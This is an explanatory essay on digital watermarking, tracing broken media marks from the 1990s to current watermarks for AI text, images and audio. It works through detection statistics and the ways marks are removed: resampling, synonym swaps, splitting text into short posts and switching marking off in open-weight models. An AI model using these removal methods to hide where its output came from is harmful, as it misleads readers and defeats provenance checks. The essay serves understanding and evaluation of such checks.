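# What decades of broken media watermarks predict for marking AI outputs

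## How a hidden mark works and what it is asked to prove

A digital watermark is a signal hidden in a picture, recording, film or text, too faint for people to notice but regular enough for a matching program to find. *Multimedia Watermarking Techniques* (Hartung and Kutter, 1999) defined it as information embedded so robustly that nobody can remove it, which was more a goal than a description of real watermarks. The paper added that a watermark usually records the origin, status or recipient of the content.

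The word "watermark" comes from papermaking. Thirteenth-century Italian mills set thin wires in their moulds, which left lines in the paper that showed against the light and identified the maker. Engadget's *Can digital watermarking protect us from generative AI?* reports that the Muzak company patented an electronic version in 1954. The method cut the sound of its recordings at 1 kHz in short bursts, like Morse code, to spell out an identification. From the 1990s on, media companies tried hidden digital marks against copying and theft. AI companies now use the same idea to show that a model made something. The AI Act also gives them a legal reason, since its transparency duties apply from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026).

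### The parts of a watermarking system

The *host* is the content that carries a mark. An *embedder* writes the mark into the host using a *key*, a secret that determines the mark's pattern. A *detector* with the matching key later tests content and returns either a score or a yes-or-no answer. Some marks can only be detected as present or absent, while others carry a *payload*, a short message such as a serial number or the name of a model. *SoK* (Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, 2024), a survey of watermarks for AI output, calls these two kinds zero-bit and multi-bit.

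A detector can report a mark in content that has none, which is a *false alarm*, or fail to detect a mark that is there, which is a *miss*. Almost every design choice trades one error against the other, or both against the quality of the host.

### Spread-spectrum marking, step by step

The classic method of the media years is spread-spectrum marking, which Ingemar Cox and colleagues published in 1997. The name comes from radio, where a sender spreads a narrow message over a far wider band than it needs, and a receiver who knows the spreading code gathers it up again. In watermarking, the song or picture plays the part of the wide band. Kirovski and Malvar (2003), in *Spread-Spectrum Watermarking of Audio Signals*, describe a simple version:

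1. The key drives a generator that produces a list of N numbers, each +1 or −1, in an order that looks random. Engineers call the numbers chips.
2. The embedder multiplies the list by a small amplitude *a* and adds it to N samples of the host. If *x* is the host and *w* the list of chips, the marked content is *y = x + a·w*.
3. The detector regenerates the same chips from the key, multiplies each sample of the content by its chip, and adds up the products.
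4. If the total exceeds a threshold, the detector reports a mark.

The method works because the mark's sum grows faster with N than the host's. The chips flip the signs of the host's samples at random, so the host's contributions largely cancel, and their sum typically differs from zero by an amount that grows only with the square root of N. The mark's contributions are all positive, since +1 times +1 and −1 times −1 are both 1, so their sum grows in proportion to N. If *σ* is the standard deviation of the host's samples, the expected score is *a·√N / σ* standard deviations above chance.

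A mark of amplitude 1, hidden in 10,000 samples of host noise with a standard deviation of 10, is too weak to detect in any single sample. Over all the samples, the mark adds up to 10,000, while the host noise typically adds up to about 1,000 in either direction, so the score is 10 standard deviations above chance. If the operator sets the threshold at 5 standard deviations, unmarked content reaches it by chance about 3 times in 10 million, and intact marked content falls below it just as rarely.

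Suppose an attack cuts the amplitude of the mark to 0.3 and changes nothing else. The expected score drops to 3, and the detector misses the mark about 98% of the time. The mark is still present, and the operator can try to recover it in three ways, each with a drawback. Lowering the threshold to 2 would catch about 84% of the weakened marks, but the detector would then flag more than 2% of all unmarked content. Embedding the mark at more than three times the amplitude would compensate for the attack, but people might hear or see it. Testing about 111,000 samples, eleven times as many as before, would bring the score back to 10, but a thumbnail or a short paragraph doesn't contain that many samples, though a film does.

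A payload has to share the samples used to detect the mark. One way to send ten bits is to split the 10,000 samples into ten blocks of 1,000 and add the pattern to each block unchanged for a 1 or inverted for a 0. Each block then scores only about 3.2. That is enough to read a bit with roughly one error in 1,300 tries, but a single block would usually fall short of the threshold of 5 for detecting a mark.

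Detection is harder in real music than in this model. Kirovski and Malvar assume Gaussian noise for their formulas and admit that the assumption is arguable. They embed the mark by changing the strength of individual frequencies between 200 Hz and 2 kHz, typically by 0.5 to 2.5 decibels, and they filter out the large swings in the spectrum before correlating. The filter cuts the variance of the host by a factor of almost four, so a detector without it would need almost four times as much music for the same result. The chips must also line up with the samples that carry them. A copy that plays slightly fast or at a slightly higher pitch misaligns them, so the detector tries 105 combinations of speed and pitch. Each try adds another chance of a false alarm. At the threshold of the worked example, 105 tries would raise the false alarm rate from 3 in 10 million to as much as 3 in 100,000.

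The pattern's location matters as much as its strength. Several earlier schemes hid their marks in the least significant bits of a file, where nobody would notice them. *Secure spread spectrum watermarking for multimedia data*, a patent by Cox, Kilian and Shamoon, points out that an attacker can randomise those bits without anyone noticing either. The patent instead puts the mark in the perceptually most significant parts of the picture or song, so that anyone who damages the mark also damages the work.

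Cox and colleagues also had their detector subtract the original image before computing the correlation, which removed most of the host noise. NIST, the US standards agency, calls detectors that use the original "non-blind" and those that do not "blind". A photographer who wants to prove ownership can keep the original, but an AI company usually lacks this advantage. Someone checking whether a stray image came from an AI model will not have the original, and NIST notes that when a model writes the mark during generation, no unmarked original ever existed.

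### Four demands on a mark

People must not notice the mark. A listening or viewing test can establish this for a single song or picture, but an AI model produces millions of outputs, and a mark can make the collection worse without making any one item worse. Zhao and colleagues imagine an image watermark that makes a model produce only excellent pictures of dogs, a flaw that no one would find by judging the pictures one at a time.

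The mark must also survive changes to the host, a property called *robustness*. Every claim of robustness needs to specify which changes it covers, because it can't cover all of them. As Zhao and colleagues observe, no detector with a low false alarm rate can find a mark after an attacker has replaced the content entirely. For deliberate changes, the patent by Cox and colleagues sets the sensible standard that adding noise should ruin the work for its purpose before it destroys the mark.

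A watermark must also resist *forgery*. A low false alarm rate shows only that unmarked content is rarely flagged by accident, and someone may still be able to get it flagged deliberately. Robustness can even help the forger. Zhao and colleagues describe someone who takes a harmless output from a model, edits it slightly into something harmful, and then blames the company, whose robust detector still finds the mark. They propose two tests for the same mark. A tolerant test checks whether content came from AI, and a strict test, which accepts only verbatim outputs, is used to hold a company responsible.

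Finally, people who lack the key should not be able to learn anything about the mark. A computer that compares many marked works may find a pattern that people cannot see, and anyone who learns the pattern is well placed to remove it or copy it into other works. The strongest version of this demand is that the watermark be *undetectable*, meaning that nobody without the key can feasibly distinguish marked outputs from unmarked ones, however many they request. This standard comes from *steganography*, the practice of hiding the existence of a message inside innocent-looking content. An undetectable mark also meets the first demand automatically, because any efficient measure of quality that showed a loss could be used to detect the mark.

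Zhao and colleagues also require the false alarm rate to hold for any fixed piece of content, with the random draw of the key as the only source of chance. This matters when someone is accused, because a detector with a low false alarm rate on typical content could still be regularly wrong about one kind of writing or photography. The guarantee is also the main advantage of a watermark over programs that look for the natural traces of AI in unmarked content. Those programs lack it, and their measured error rates are typically no lower than 1 in 1,000.

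### Signed metadata, fingerprints and logs

A watermark is one of several ways to record where content came from, and the others fail in different ways. *Signed metadata* is a note attached to a file that records how the file was made, with a cryptographic signature that exposes tampering. The leading standard is C2PA, from a coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. IPTC (2026), the news industry's standards body, considers it the only technology that fits the description of signed metadata in the EU's code of practice on marking. Tony Rodriguez of Digimarc, a company that sells watermarks, compared a watermark to part of a letter inside an envelope and metadata to writing on the outside. Many websites ignore or drop metadata, and a screenshot leaves it behind, whereas a good watermark can survive a screenshot or a re-recording, according to ITU, the United Nations agency for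 telecommunications. But a signature is far harder to fake than most watermarks. NIST suggests using both on the same image.

*Fingerprinting* and *logging* add nothing to the content. A fingerprint is a short code that a program computes from the pixels, frames or sound waves and compares with codes already on file, with some tolerance for edits. A log is the provider's own record of what its model produced. With no mark to remove, an attacker can only alter the work until it no longer matches. Both methods need a registry, and under the EU code neither is enough alone. The law firm PLMJ reports that the code describes fingerprints as better suited to sound and images, and logs to text. Zhao and colleagues note that recording all outputs would require storage and coordination between companies, would expose private conversations, and could not cover open-source models, which run on other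 people's machines. In 2024, NIST found too little research on the idea to judge how well it would work.

### Five jobs and their adversaries

Watermarks have had five main uses. In *copy control*, a player or recorder checks for the mark and blocks playback or copying if it finds it. Blu-ray players, for example, check film soundtracks for a mark called Cinavia. For *proof of ownership*, the mark identifies the rights holder. For *tracing*, each recipient gets a copy with a different payload, so a leaked copy identifies the person who leaked it, provided somebody kept the list of who received what. *Broadcast monitoring* uses marks in the audio of programmes and advertisements to record what was broadcast and who was tuned in. The ratings company Nielsen has long used this method. The newest use is to show that *AI made something*.

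The signal processing can be the same in all five. The people around it differ.

| Job | Who wants the mark gone | Who wants it faked | How people read a missing mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy control | Anyone who wants to copy the work, often the owner of the player | Someone who wants a pirated copy to pass as licensed, or who puts "do not copy" marks on free works to discredit the scheme | The work is free to copy |
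| Proof of ownership | An infringer | A rival who claims the work | As no evidence; the owner must prove the claim in another way |
| Tracing a leaked copy | The leaker | The leaker, to throw suspicion on another recipient | The source remains unknown |
| Broadcast monitoring | Hardly anyone | A station that wants credit for airtime or audiences it did not deliver | The item did not air, or nobody had it on |
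| Showing that AI made something | Someone who passes AI output off as human work or as a real recording | Someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph, or to blame a company's model | Often, that a person made it |

Broadcast monitoring is the easiest job for a watermark. The station that transmits the mark generally benefits when it survives, and the threats are compression and bad reception, which do not adapt. Copy control is the hardest job. Attackers have the marked work at home and a working detector inside the player, and if one person defeats the mark, everyone else can benefit.

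Marking AI outputs does not fit neatly at either end because it serves several purposes. Zhao and colleagues mention misinformation, fraud, student essays, attribution to a particular model, and filtering AI output from the training data for new models. A swindler has every reason to remove a mark, but someone who posts an AI picture of a castle has none, so a fragile mark would be enough for a company that only wants to keep that picture out of its training data.

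The last column of the table is the most troublesome for AI. Treating an unmarked work as human would be reasonable if every generator marked its output and every mark survived. Before the EU duty existed, Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, told Engadget that plenty of companies were under no pressure to watermark anything, and that voluntary measures fail where people gain by avoiding them. A legal duty puts pressure on the companies it covers, but it does less to stop someone from downloading an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can run and change, and switching the marking off.

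This makes the media record hard to use as a forecast. Some marks failed because the technology was poor. For example, the pattern was easy to estimate, or the detector lost its alignment when a copy played slightly fast. Better mathematics might fix such problems, and so might an AI company's control over its content from the first pixel or word. Other marks may have failed because of the job they were given, which put the marked work in the hands of the people most eager to defeat the mark, or required a conclusion that the absence of a mark could not support. A better embedder would not have prevented those failures, and AI companies that use marks for a similar job should expect similar trouble. The forecast for each kind of failure therefore depends on whether the job or the technology caused it.

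## How AI text, images and audio are marked today

AI companies watermark text as they generate it. A written sentence contains no faint noise in which to hide a signal, so the mark has to lie in the choice of words, which the company controls from the start. Images and audio do contain such noise, and the main commercial system for them, Google's SynthID, marks them after they are generated, much as record companies in the 1990s could only mark songs that already existed.

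### A key in place of a random number

A language model writes one *token*, a word or piece of a word, at a time. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, then uses a random number to choose which one to write. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "The weather today was cold and…", where "overcast" and "grey" would both fit and "sugary" is very unlikely.

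Most text watermarks now in use replace that random number with one that anyone with the key can recompute. The program feeds the key and the last few tokens into a *pseudorandom function*, a formula whose output looks random to anyone without the key but is always the same for the same input. If only the key went in, every position would get the same numbers, and the model would favour the same words throughout. To test a passage, the detector recomputes the numbers for each token and measures whether the words fit them better than chance would explain. It needs the text and the key, but not the prompt.

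*Keyrings and TextOrca*, from the French AI company Mistral, compares this to tossing coins. Someone who uses a secret formula to produce heads and tails gets a sequence that looks like fair coin tosses, and can recompute it later. A real coin has only a 1 in 4,096 chance of matching 12 results in a row. A word usually carries less evidence than a toss, because the model already favours some words before the key is applied.

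### Aaronson's proposal of 2022

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then at OpenAI, proposed a rule that several newer methods still build on. The key and the preceding tokens give each candidate token a number *R* between 0 and 1. The model then writes the token with the largest *R^(1/p)*, where *p* is that token's probability.

Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 0.6 and "grey" 0.4, and the key gives them *R* values of 0.5 and 0.7. "Overcast" scores 0.5^(1/0.6), or 0.31, and "grey" scores 0.7^(1/0.4), or 0.41, so the model writes "grey". The exponent lowers the scores of unlikely words, so a word with a probability of 0.01 would need an *R* above 0.99 to beat "grey". *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, describes the rule as a race in which every token runs a lane of random length at a speed equal to its probability. Over many races, "overcast"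 wins 60% of the time, which matches its probability.

The detector looks up the *R* of each token in the passage and gives the token a score of −ln(1 − *R*), which averages 1 in unmarked text. In marked text, the chosen tokens tend to have a high *R*. A token that had a probability of 0.5 scores 1.5 on average, and one with a probability of 0.1 scores about 2.9. Two hundred even choices between two words would add up to about 300 instead of 200, which is seven standard deviations above the average for unmarked text.

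Researchers call Aaronson's method *distortion-free* because every token keeps its original probability when averaged over all possible keys. But a company uses only one key, and Aaronson's rule then always produces the same token after the same preceding words, so someone who asks twice for a poem about autumn gets the same poem twice. For this kind of reason, Stanford CRFM's *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) counts Aaronson's method among those that systematically bias a model's output.

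The disagreement is mostly about what the watermark must leave unchanged. Sander and colleagues note that the rule preserves the probability of each token, but not of a whole answer in which the same few words recur, as they often do in code and long chains of reasoning. The usual fix is to return to ordinary random numbers when a sequence repeats, and Google's system leaves repeated sequences unmarked. This handles repetition within one answer, but variety between two answers to the same prompt needs extra randomness, which weakens the mark.

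### The green list and its score

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that keeps the random number and changes the probabilities instead. Before each token, a pseudorandom rule based on the preceding text splits the vocabulary into a green list and the rest. The program raises the odds of every green token by a fixed factor, and the model then chooses as usual. Marked text therefore contains more green tokens than chance would give.

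This does alter the model, even on average over all keys. At one of the strengths tested in the paper, the odds of a green word rise by a factor of about 7.4. If two words are equally likely and only one is green, their probabilities become 88% and 12%. That does no harm if the words are "overcast" and "grey". But suppose the model is 99% sure of the right word and has one wrong alternative. If only the wrong word is green, the right one falls to 93%. If only the right word is green, it rises to 99.9%, which doesn't make up for the loss. Over all keys the right word averages 97.7%, so the mark more than doubles the error rate at that position. *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models* (2024) accepts that the green list distorts text, but adds that well-chosen settings can give a strong mark with minimal loss of quality.

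The green list has the simplest detector of all. It counts the green words and computes

*z = (G − gT) / √(T·g·(1 − g))*

where *T* is the number of words, *G* the number on the list and *g* the share expected by chance. The result is the number of standard deviations above chance. With 200 words, half of them expected to be green and 130 actually green, *z* is 30 divided by 7.07, or 4.2. An unmarked passage scores that high about once in 90,000 times.

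If someone replaces half of the passage with unmarked words, about 65 of the 100 remaining words and about 50 of the 100 new ones are green. The expected count is 115, and *z* falls to about 2.1. An unedited passage of only 50 words gets the same score, with 32.5 green words expected instead of 25. An operator who accepts one false alarm in 1,000 has to set the threshold at about 3.1, and both passages would usually fall below it. The half-replaced text would need 800 words, four times as many, to reach 4.2 again.

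The calculation assumes that the new words come in one block. Scattered edits do more damage because the list for each word depends on the word before it, so changing one word also spoils the check on the next. If someone replaces half the words at random, only a quarter of the original words still follow their original predecessor, and *z* falls to about 1.1. Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2024) point out in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* that changing every other word leaves none of the lists recoverable. Their own method uses one fixed green list for all positions, so an edit affects the check on only the edited word. But the model then favours the same words everywhere, and an outsider who collects enough text can learn which ones.

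### SynthID-Text and its tournament

Google DeepMind's method, which Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, runs a knockout tournament for every token:

1. The model draws a set of candidates at random according to their probabilities, so a likely word can enter many times.
2. The key and the four preceding tokens give each word in the vocabulary a bit, 0 or 1, for every round.
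3. In each round the candidates meet in pairs. The one with the higher bit for that round goes through, and a random choice settles ties.
4. The model writes the winner of the last round.

The detector recomputes the bits and averages them over every token and round. The average is close to 0.5 in unmarked text and higher in marked text.

A full tournament of 30 rounds, the number in the published tests, would need about a billion candidates. The program gets the same result by adjusting the probabilities round by round. After one round, a word with probability *p* and bit *b* has the probability *p·(1 + b − m)*, where *m* is the probability-weighted average bit of all the words. If "overcast" and "grey" start at 50% each, and the key gives "overcast" a 1 and "grey" a 0, "overcast" rises to 75%. If the bits are reversed, it falls to 25%, and if they are equal, it stays at 50%. The probability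 of "overcast" averaged over all keys is still 50%, but the word the model writes now has an average bit of 0.625.

With two candidates in each match, SynthID-Text leaves the probabilities unchanged on average, as Aaronson's rule does. Matches between three or more candidates give a stronger signal but alter the probabilities.

Google tested the effect on quality by sending part of Gemini's live traffic to a watermarked model. Over nearly 20 million responses, the share that users gave a thumbs-up differed by 0.01% between marked and unmarked text, and the share with a thumbs-down by 0.02%. Neither difference was statistically significant. People who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality either. This is good evidence that readers do not notice the mark in an individual answer. It is weaker evidence about variety, since someone who sees one answer cannot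 tell whether the next person got nearly the same one.

### textGrain and the price of variety

OpenAI released its own text watermark, textGrain, in October 2026. It wanted more control over the trade-off between how easily a detector finds the mark and how much answers to the same prompt differ. According to OpenAI, the system prepares several adjusted sets of probabilities at each step, which average out to the model's original probabilities. The key selects one set, and the model then makes a fresh random choice from it.

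*AI写的字，开始自带"暗号"* (Fan Xiaoli 樊晓丽, 2026) relates a simplified example that Xiang Li, the first author of the technical report, gave in an interview with a Chinese newspaper. In the example, the model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half of the keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. The average across keys is unchanged, and both words remain possible under any key. OpenAI measures how much the key reduces *entropy*, the amount of randomness in a choice. An even choice between two words has 1 bit of entropy and a 70–30 choice has 0.88, so the key uses up 12% of the randomness. textGrain lets the company set that share in advance.

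Editing may make textGrain's mark harder to detect than Aaronson's. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, proved that in some heavily edited texts Aaronson's mark is still detectable but no test can detect textGrain's. Their theorem covers very long texts of *n* tokens, where both the surviving share of marked tokens and the model's uncertainty about each token shrink as *n* grows. If the uncertainty shrinks like *n^(−1/4)*, Aaronson's mark stays detectable as long as the surviving share shrinks more slowly than *n^(−3/8)*. For textGrain the limit is *n^(−1/4)*. At 10,000 tokens these expressions equal about 3% and 10%, but the theorem is about rates and does not fix the exact percentages. The difference arises because textGrain sorts its adjusted probabilities into a fixed number of sets. The paper gives another method that uses up equally little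 randomness and remains detectable where textGrain does not.

Each developer's comparison favours its own method. OpenAI found that textGrain detected a similar or higher share of marked texts than SynthID-Text. Sander and colleagues tested 200-token answers, holding their variety equal across methods, at a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. They detected 89% with both SynthID-Text and textGrain, and 91% with Meta's TextSeal2. The gaps widened with *speculative decoding*, a common technique that saves time by having a small model draft several tokens and a large one check them and replace some. The replacements made up about a third of the text, and older methods lose the mark there or split it between keys. Detection fell to 50% for SynthID-Text, 67% for textGrain and 89% for TextSeal2. Mistral reports 91–95% for its own method on 256-token answers, ahead of all three.

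Those rankings deserve little weight, and the high percentages may not carry over to commercial products. OpenAI's figures for its own product are lower, even at a false alarm rate of 1 in 100, which is ten times as high. Its detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. Sander and colleagues tested a small open model. The difference could come from OpenAI using a larger model with more predictable word choices, or a weaker setting of the mark.

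OpenAI also measured the effect of edits. Fan reports that in 400-token texts, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%. If each swap removed only the swapped word from the count, a rough calculation like the one for the green list would predict detection rates of about 85% and 68%. The measured losses are about what we would expect if each swap also spoiled the check on two of the words after it.

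### Facts, code and proofreading

All these methods work only when the model can choose between words. In a single round of Google's tournament, an even choice between two words raises the average bit by 0.125. If one word has a 99% probability and there is one alternative, the increase is only 0.005, and if one word is certain, it is zero. A passage made up of 99% choices would have to be about 640 times as long as one made up of even choices to give the same evidence.

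A watermark key can affect text only where the model has a choice of words. Anthropic gives the example of the title of Newton's *Principia*, where only "Mathematica" can come next. The same goes for the answer to "2 + 2 =". Code offers few free choices outside its comments, because a different term would often break the program. When Claude corrects the grammar of somebody's essay, nearly all the words remain the writer's, so only the few corrections can carry the mark. When Claude translates a text, it chooses every word, so the whole translation carries the mark even though a person may have written the original.

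Rijo reports that OpenAI found detection "substantially lower" in mathematics. Detection also varies by language. In a test across the 24 official languages of the EU, OpenAI detected 69.0% of texts in Spanish but 42.2% in Romanian, at a false alarm rate of 1%. It could raise detection rates in the weaker languages by strengthening the watermark. The EU's code of practice on marking allows for the difficulty of detecting some outputs by not requiring watermarks in code snippets or in outputs shorter than 200 tokens, about 150 English words.

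A better detector cannot overcome this limit. Sander and colleagues proved that the evidence a distortion-free method gets from a token cannot exceed the randomness it removes from the choice of that token. A green list can exceed this bound by biasing the model towards words it would not otherwise have produced, but in a factual answer some of those words will be wrong.

### Pictures and sound

An image has far more room for a watermark than a paragraph of text. A 1,024 by 1,024 image has over a million pixels that can carry a signal, while a short answer has a few hundred words, and the model has little choice about many of them. Image watermarks use this room in two main ways.

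SynthID-Image, Google's system for marking finished pictures, uses a trained embedder. During training, one neural network makes small changes to a picture, and a second network tries to detect them. Between these two steps, the training program damages the picture at random, for example by cropping, resizing or compressing it. It then adjusts both networks to reduce both visible changes and missed marks. The resulting mark does the same job as a spread-spectrum mark, but its pattern comes from training rather than from an engineer's design. Such a mark can be expected to survive the kinds of damage used in training, but its survival of other kinds is less certain.

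AudioSeal, which Meta researchers published in 2024, applies the idea to speech. Its embedder adds a faint sound to a recording, and training penalises whatever a listener would be likely to hear. The detector scores every sample of the recording, thousands per second, so it can show which part of a clip is synthetic. The researchers trained it to do this by removing the mark from random stretches of audio. If a cloning service applied the mark, and someone spliced one cloned sentence into a genuine interview, that sentence would be marked and the audio on either side would not.

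The alternative works only with certain generators. A *diffusion model* starts from a grid of random numbers, called the starting noise, and removes noise step by step until an image appears. Tree-Ring, which Yuxin Wen and colleagues proposed in 2023, puts the mark into that noise. It takes the noise's Fourier transform, which describes the grid as a sum of waves, and writes a pattern of concentric rings into it. The model then generates the picture as usual. To check a picture, the detector runs the model's steps approximately backwards, recovers an estimate of the starting noise, and looks for the rings. Rings look the same after a rotation, so turning the picture does not put the detector out of alignment, as it often did with older marks.

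The rings make the starting noise slightly less random than the noise the model was trained on. Gaussian Shading, by Zijin Yang and colleagues (2024), avoids this. It encrypts a payload so that its bits look random, then uses each bit to set whether one number in the noise is positive or negative. The size of the number remains random. As long as the encryption gives a fresh pattern for every picture, the marked noise has the same statistics as ordinary noise. The published version repeats a 256-bit payload 64 times to fill 16,384 numbers, and the detector takes a majority vote on each bit. Even if it recovers each sign correctly only 70% of the time, the vote is wrong for fewer than one bit in 1,000.

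A mark in the starting noise influences the whole composition, so an attacker has no separate layer to remove. But to check each picture, the detector has to run the generator, or one much like it, backwards. A trained embedder can mark any picture, however it was made, and its detector needs only a single pass. That makes it practical for one company to use another's system, and OpenAI now puts Google's SynthID into its own images.

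### How C2PA metadata is signed and checked

C2PA metadata doesn't alter the content. When a program creates a file, it writes a set of statements, for example that a particular AI tool generated the picture at a particular time. It then computes a *hash* of the picture data, a short code that changes completely if even one bit of the data changes, and adds it to the statements. It signs the bundle with the company's private key and attaches a certificate in which an outside authority confirms that the matching public key belongs to the company.

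Anyone can check the result with a program that recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the bundle. The program also verifies the signature with the public key and checks that the certificate comes from an authority it trusts. If all three checks succeed, the statements come from that company and nobody has changed the file since. Each check passes or fails, with no score or threshold, and an accidental match is so unlikely that it can be ignored. The checks don't establish whether the statements are true, which depends on the company that signed them.

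The same precision makes the metadata brittle, because any change to the picture data breaks the match. An editing program that supports C2PA can sign a new bundle that refers to the old one, but other programs may drop the metadata. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) gives such losses as the reason for adding SynthID. OpenAI's checking service for developers returns "not detected" for a file without metadata, and the company warns that it can return the same result when the metadata shows signs of tampering. Someone who sees only the result may therefore be unable to tell an ordinary screenshot from a doctored file.

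### Which companies mark what

In December 2026 the three largest Western developers had the following marks in use:

| | Text | Images | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text, worldwide | C2PA on supported files | None listed |
| Google | SynthID-Text in Gemini | SynthID | SynthID |
| OpenAI | textGrain, by default only in the EU | SynthID and C2PA | SynthID |

Anthropic announced its text watermark in August 2026, to comply with the EU's AI Act. It applies the mark everywhere because, it says, it does not yet have a durable way to limit it to one region. Anthropic first promised the mark for future models and has since added it to many older ones. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the Fable and Mythos models from 5 to 5.2, Opus 3 and the Opus models from 4.5 to 5.5, the Sonnet models from 4.5 to 5.5, and Haiku 4.5 and 5.5. Six of the older models,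 Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5, may not carry the mark reliably if a developer changes the settings that control how often the model picks less likely words. At the lowest "temperature", for instance, a model always picks the most likely word, so the watermark key cannot affect the choice.

Anthropic acknowledges that a detected mark shows only that Claude probably processed a text, and that the absence of a mark shows even less. Claude may only have translated, summarised or proofread a marked text, and someone may have changed it afterwards. A text with no detected mark may be too short, or come from an older model or an unsupported product, or somebody may have paraphrased it, translated it or mixed it into other writing. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, adds that most people cannot test for the mark, since Anthropic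 gives only selected organisations access to the detector.

Google's SynthID is a set of separate methods for marking text, images, audio and video. Google has marked more than 100 billion images and videos with it, according to a company figure cited in maxrave.dev's *OpenAI adds SynthID watermarking and previews a public image verification tool*. Google has released the text version as open source, so other developers can add it to their own models.

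OpenAI took longer to mark text than images or audio. In August 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had had a working text watermark for about a year but had not released it, as Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* recounts. OpenAI added SynthID to images in May 2026 and to audio in July, then introduced a text watermark, textGrain, in October. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology "with significant limitations". ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, mark text for users in the EU. Elsewhere, customers who build on OpenAI's models can turn the mark on, but it is off by default.

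Each company's text detector finds only that company's marks, because the companies use different keys and often different methods. An editor checking a paragraph of unknown origin would have to try each detector. If five companies each ran a detector at the 1% false alarm rate used in OpenAI's published tests, about one in twenty unmarked paragraphs would trigger at least one detector.

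## Removal by distortion, from resampled pictures to regenerated ones

In November 1997 Markus Kuhn, a doctoral student at Cambridge, released StirMark, a free program that alters a picture roughly as printing and rescanning it on good equipment would. It stretches, shears, shifts and rotates the picture by random amounts too small to notice, computes new pixels, and adds a slight error to their values. Kuhn (1997) reported in *StirMark* that the program defeated every marking tool he could find "more or less reliably", especially if JPEG compression followed. One of those tools came from Digimarc and shipped with Adobe Photoshop. Kuhn meant StirMark as a minimum standard, not an attack on any particular mark, and considered a mark that failed it unacceptably easy to break.

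### How a detector loses its place

Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn explained in *Attacks on Copyright Marking Systems* (1998) why such small changes did so much harm. A spread-spectrum mark withstands noise very well, but the detector must match each sample to the chip it carries.

In the worked example of 10,000 samples, the intact mark scores 10 standard deviations above chance. Adding noise as strong as the host would ruin the song but lower the score only to about 7. Deleting a single sample, such as the 501st, lowers the score to 0.5. Every later sample moves up one place and is multiplied by its neighbour's chip, so those products cancel and only the first 500 samples still count towards the mark.

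Petitcolas and colleagues did this to recordings by cutting them into chunks of 500 samples and deleting or duplicating one sample in each. After filtering, the change was almost inaudible, even in classical music. In a voice recording, they could alter one sample in 50 without audible effect. Deleting some columns of pixels and duplicating others had the same result on pictures marked with SysCoP, a commercial program.

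Rotation misaligns almost every pixel in a picture. Turning a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels by one degree moves the pixels at the left and right edges by almost 9 pixels. Only those within about 29 pixels of the centre, a quarter of one percent of the picture, move by half a pixel or less.

A mark in a picture's coarse features survives more displacement, but only up to a point. Petitcolas and colleagues marked a photograph using Cox and colleagues' method, which uses the 1,000 strongest frequency components. StirMark cut the detector's score from 21.08 to 3.74, well below the threshold. An unmarked picture scores about 0, give or take 1, so chance would produce a 3.74 only about once in 10,000 pictures. Part of the mark survived, but too little for a detector that has to avoid false alarms.

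### Why combinations did more damage

Many of the better schemes survived when Petitcolas and colleagues applied rotation, resizing or compression alone. They failed against combinations, for two reasons.

Losses from separate distortions multiply, so a watermark that survives each one alone can be missed when they are combined. Suppose an intact mark scores 10 and the detection threshold is 5. Compression or a slight warp that leaves 60% of the score lowers it to 6, which is still detectable. Together they lower it to 3.6, which is below the threshold.

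A detector can undo a rotation by trying many angles, but each further kind of distortion multiplies the number of tests. If it tries 20 values each for rotation, shear, horizontal stretch and vertical stretch, it has to run 160,000 tests, and the false alarm rate in the worked example rises from 3 in 10 million to as much as 5%. A threshold of about 7 would bring the rate back down, but the detector would then be more likely to miss a mark weakened by other damage. StirMark could also bend a picture by different amounts in different places, which no short list of angles and stretches can describe.

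In 1997 the record industry's international federation, the IFPI, called for a mark that would carry 20 bits per second and survive a 10% change of speed, strong use of the tone controls, and two conversions from digital to analogue and back. Broadcasters and listeners do these things to recordings anyway. But the IFPI also demanded that there be no other way to remove the mark without making the sound unusable, which covers any attack invented later. Petitcolas and colleagues concluded that a system meeting the robustness requirements would have far too little capacity for the message. They did not think marking was hopeless, since most real uses need only part of the list. A mark for auditing radio broadcasts, for example, has to survive only natural interference.

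### The mosaic attack

In 1998, Petitcolas and colleagues described an attack that left every marked pixel unchanged. It targeted a system that looked for stolen pictures on the web by downloading pictures and testing each for a mark. They cut a marked picture into small pieces and wrote a web page that displayed them edge to edge. Visitors saw exactly the original picture, but the search program found only the separate pieces.

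The attack cuts a picture into pieces too small to test for a mark. *The information hiding homepage* demonstrates it on a photograph of King's College Chapel, cut into six pieces, and says that marking methods of the time typically had difficulty with pictures below about 100 by 100 pixels. In the worked example, cutting the 10,000 samples into 25 pieces of 400 leaves each piece with a score of 2, although the whole would still score 10.

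An attacker can defeat a stronger mark by cutting the picture into smaller pieces. The remedy is for the search program to assemble the page as a browser would and test what the visitor sees. Petitcolas and colleagues noted that the program would still have to buy pictures from sites that charge for them before it could check them.

This lesson applies to AI outputs because it depends on how people look for marks, not on the type of mark. If a long AI-written text is split into a series of short posts, each post may be too short to test. A platform that stores the whole series can join the posts before testing, but an outside checker who sees only one post cannot.

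### Repairs and what they cost

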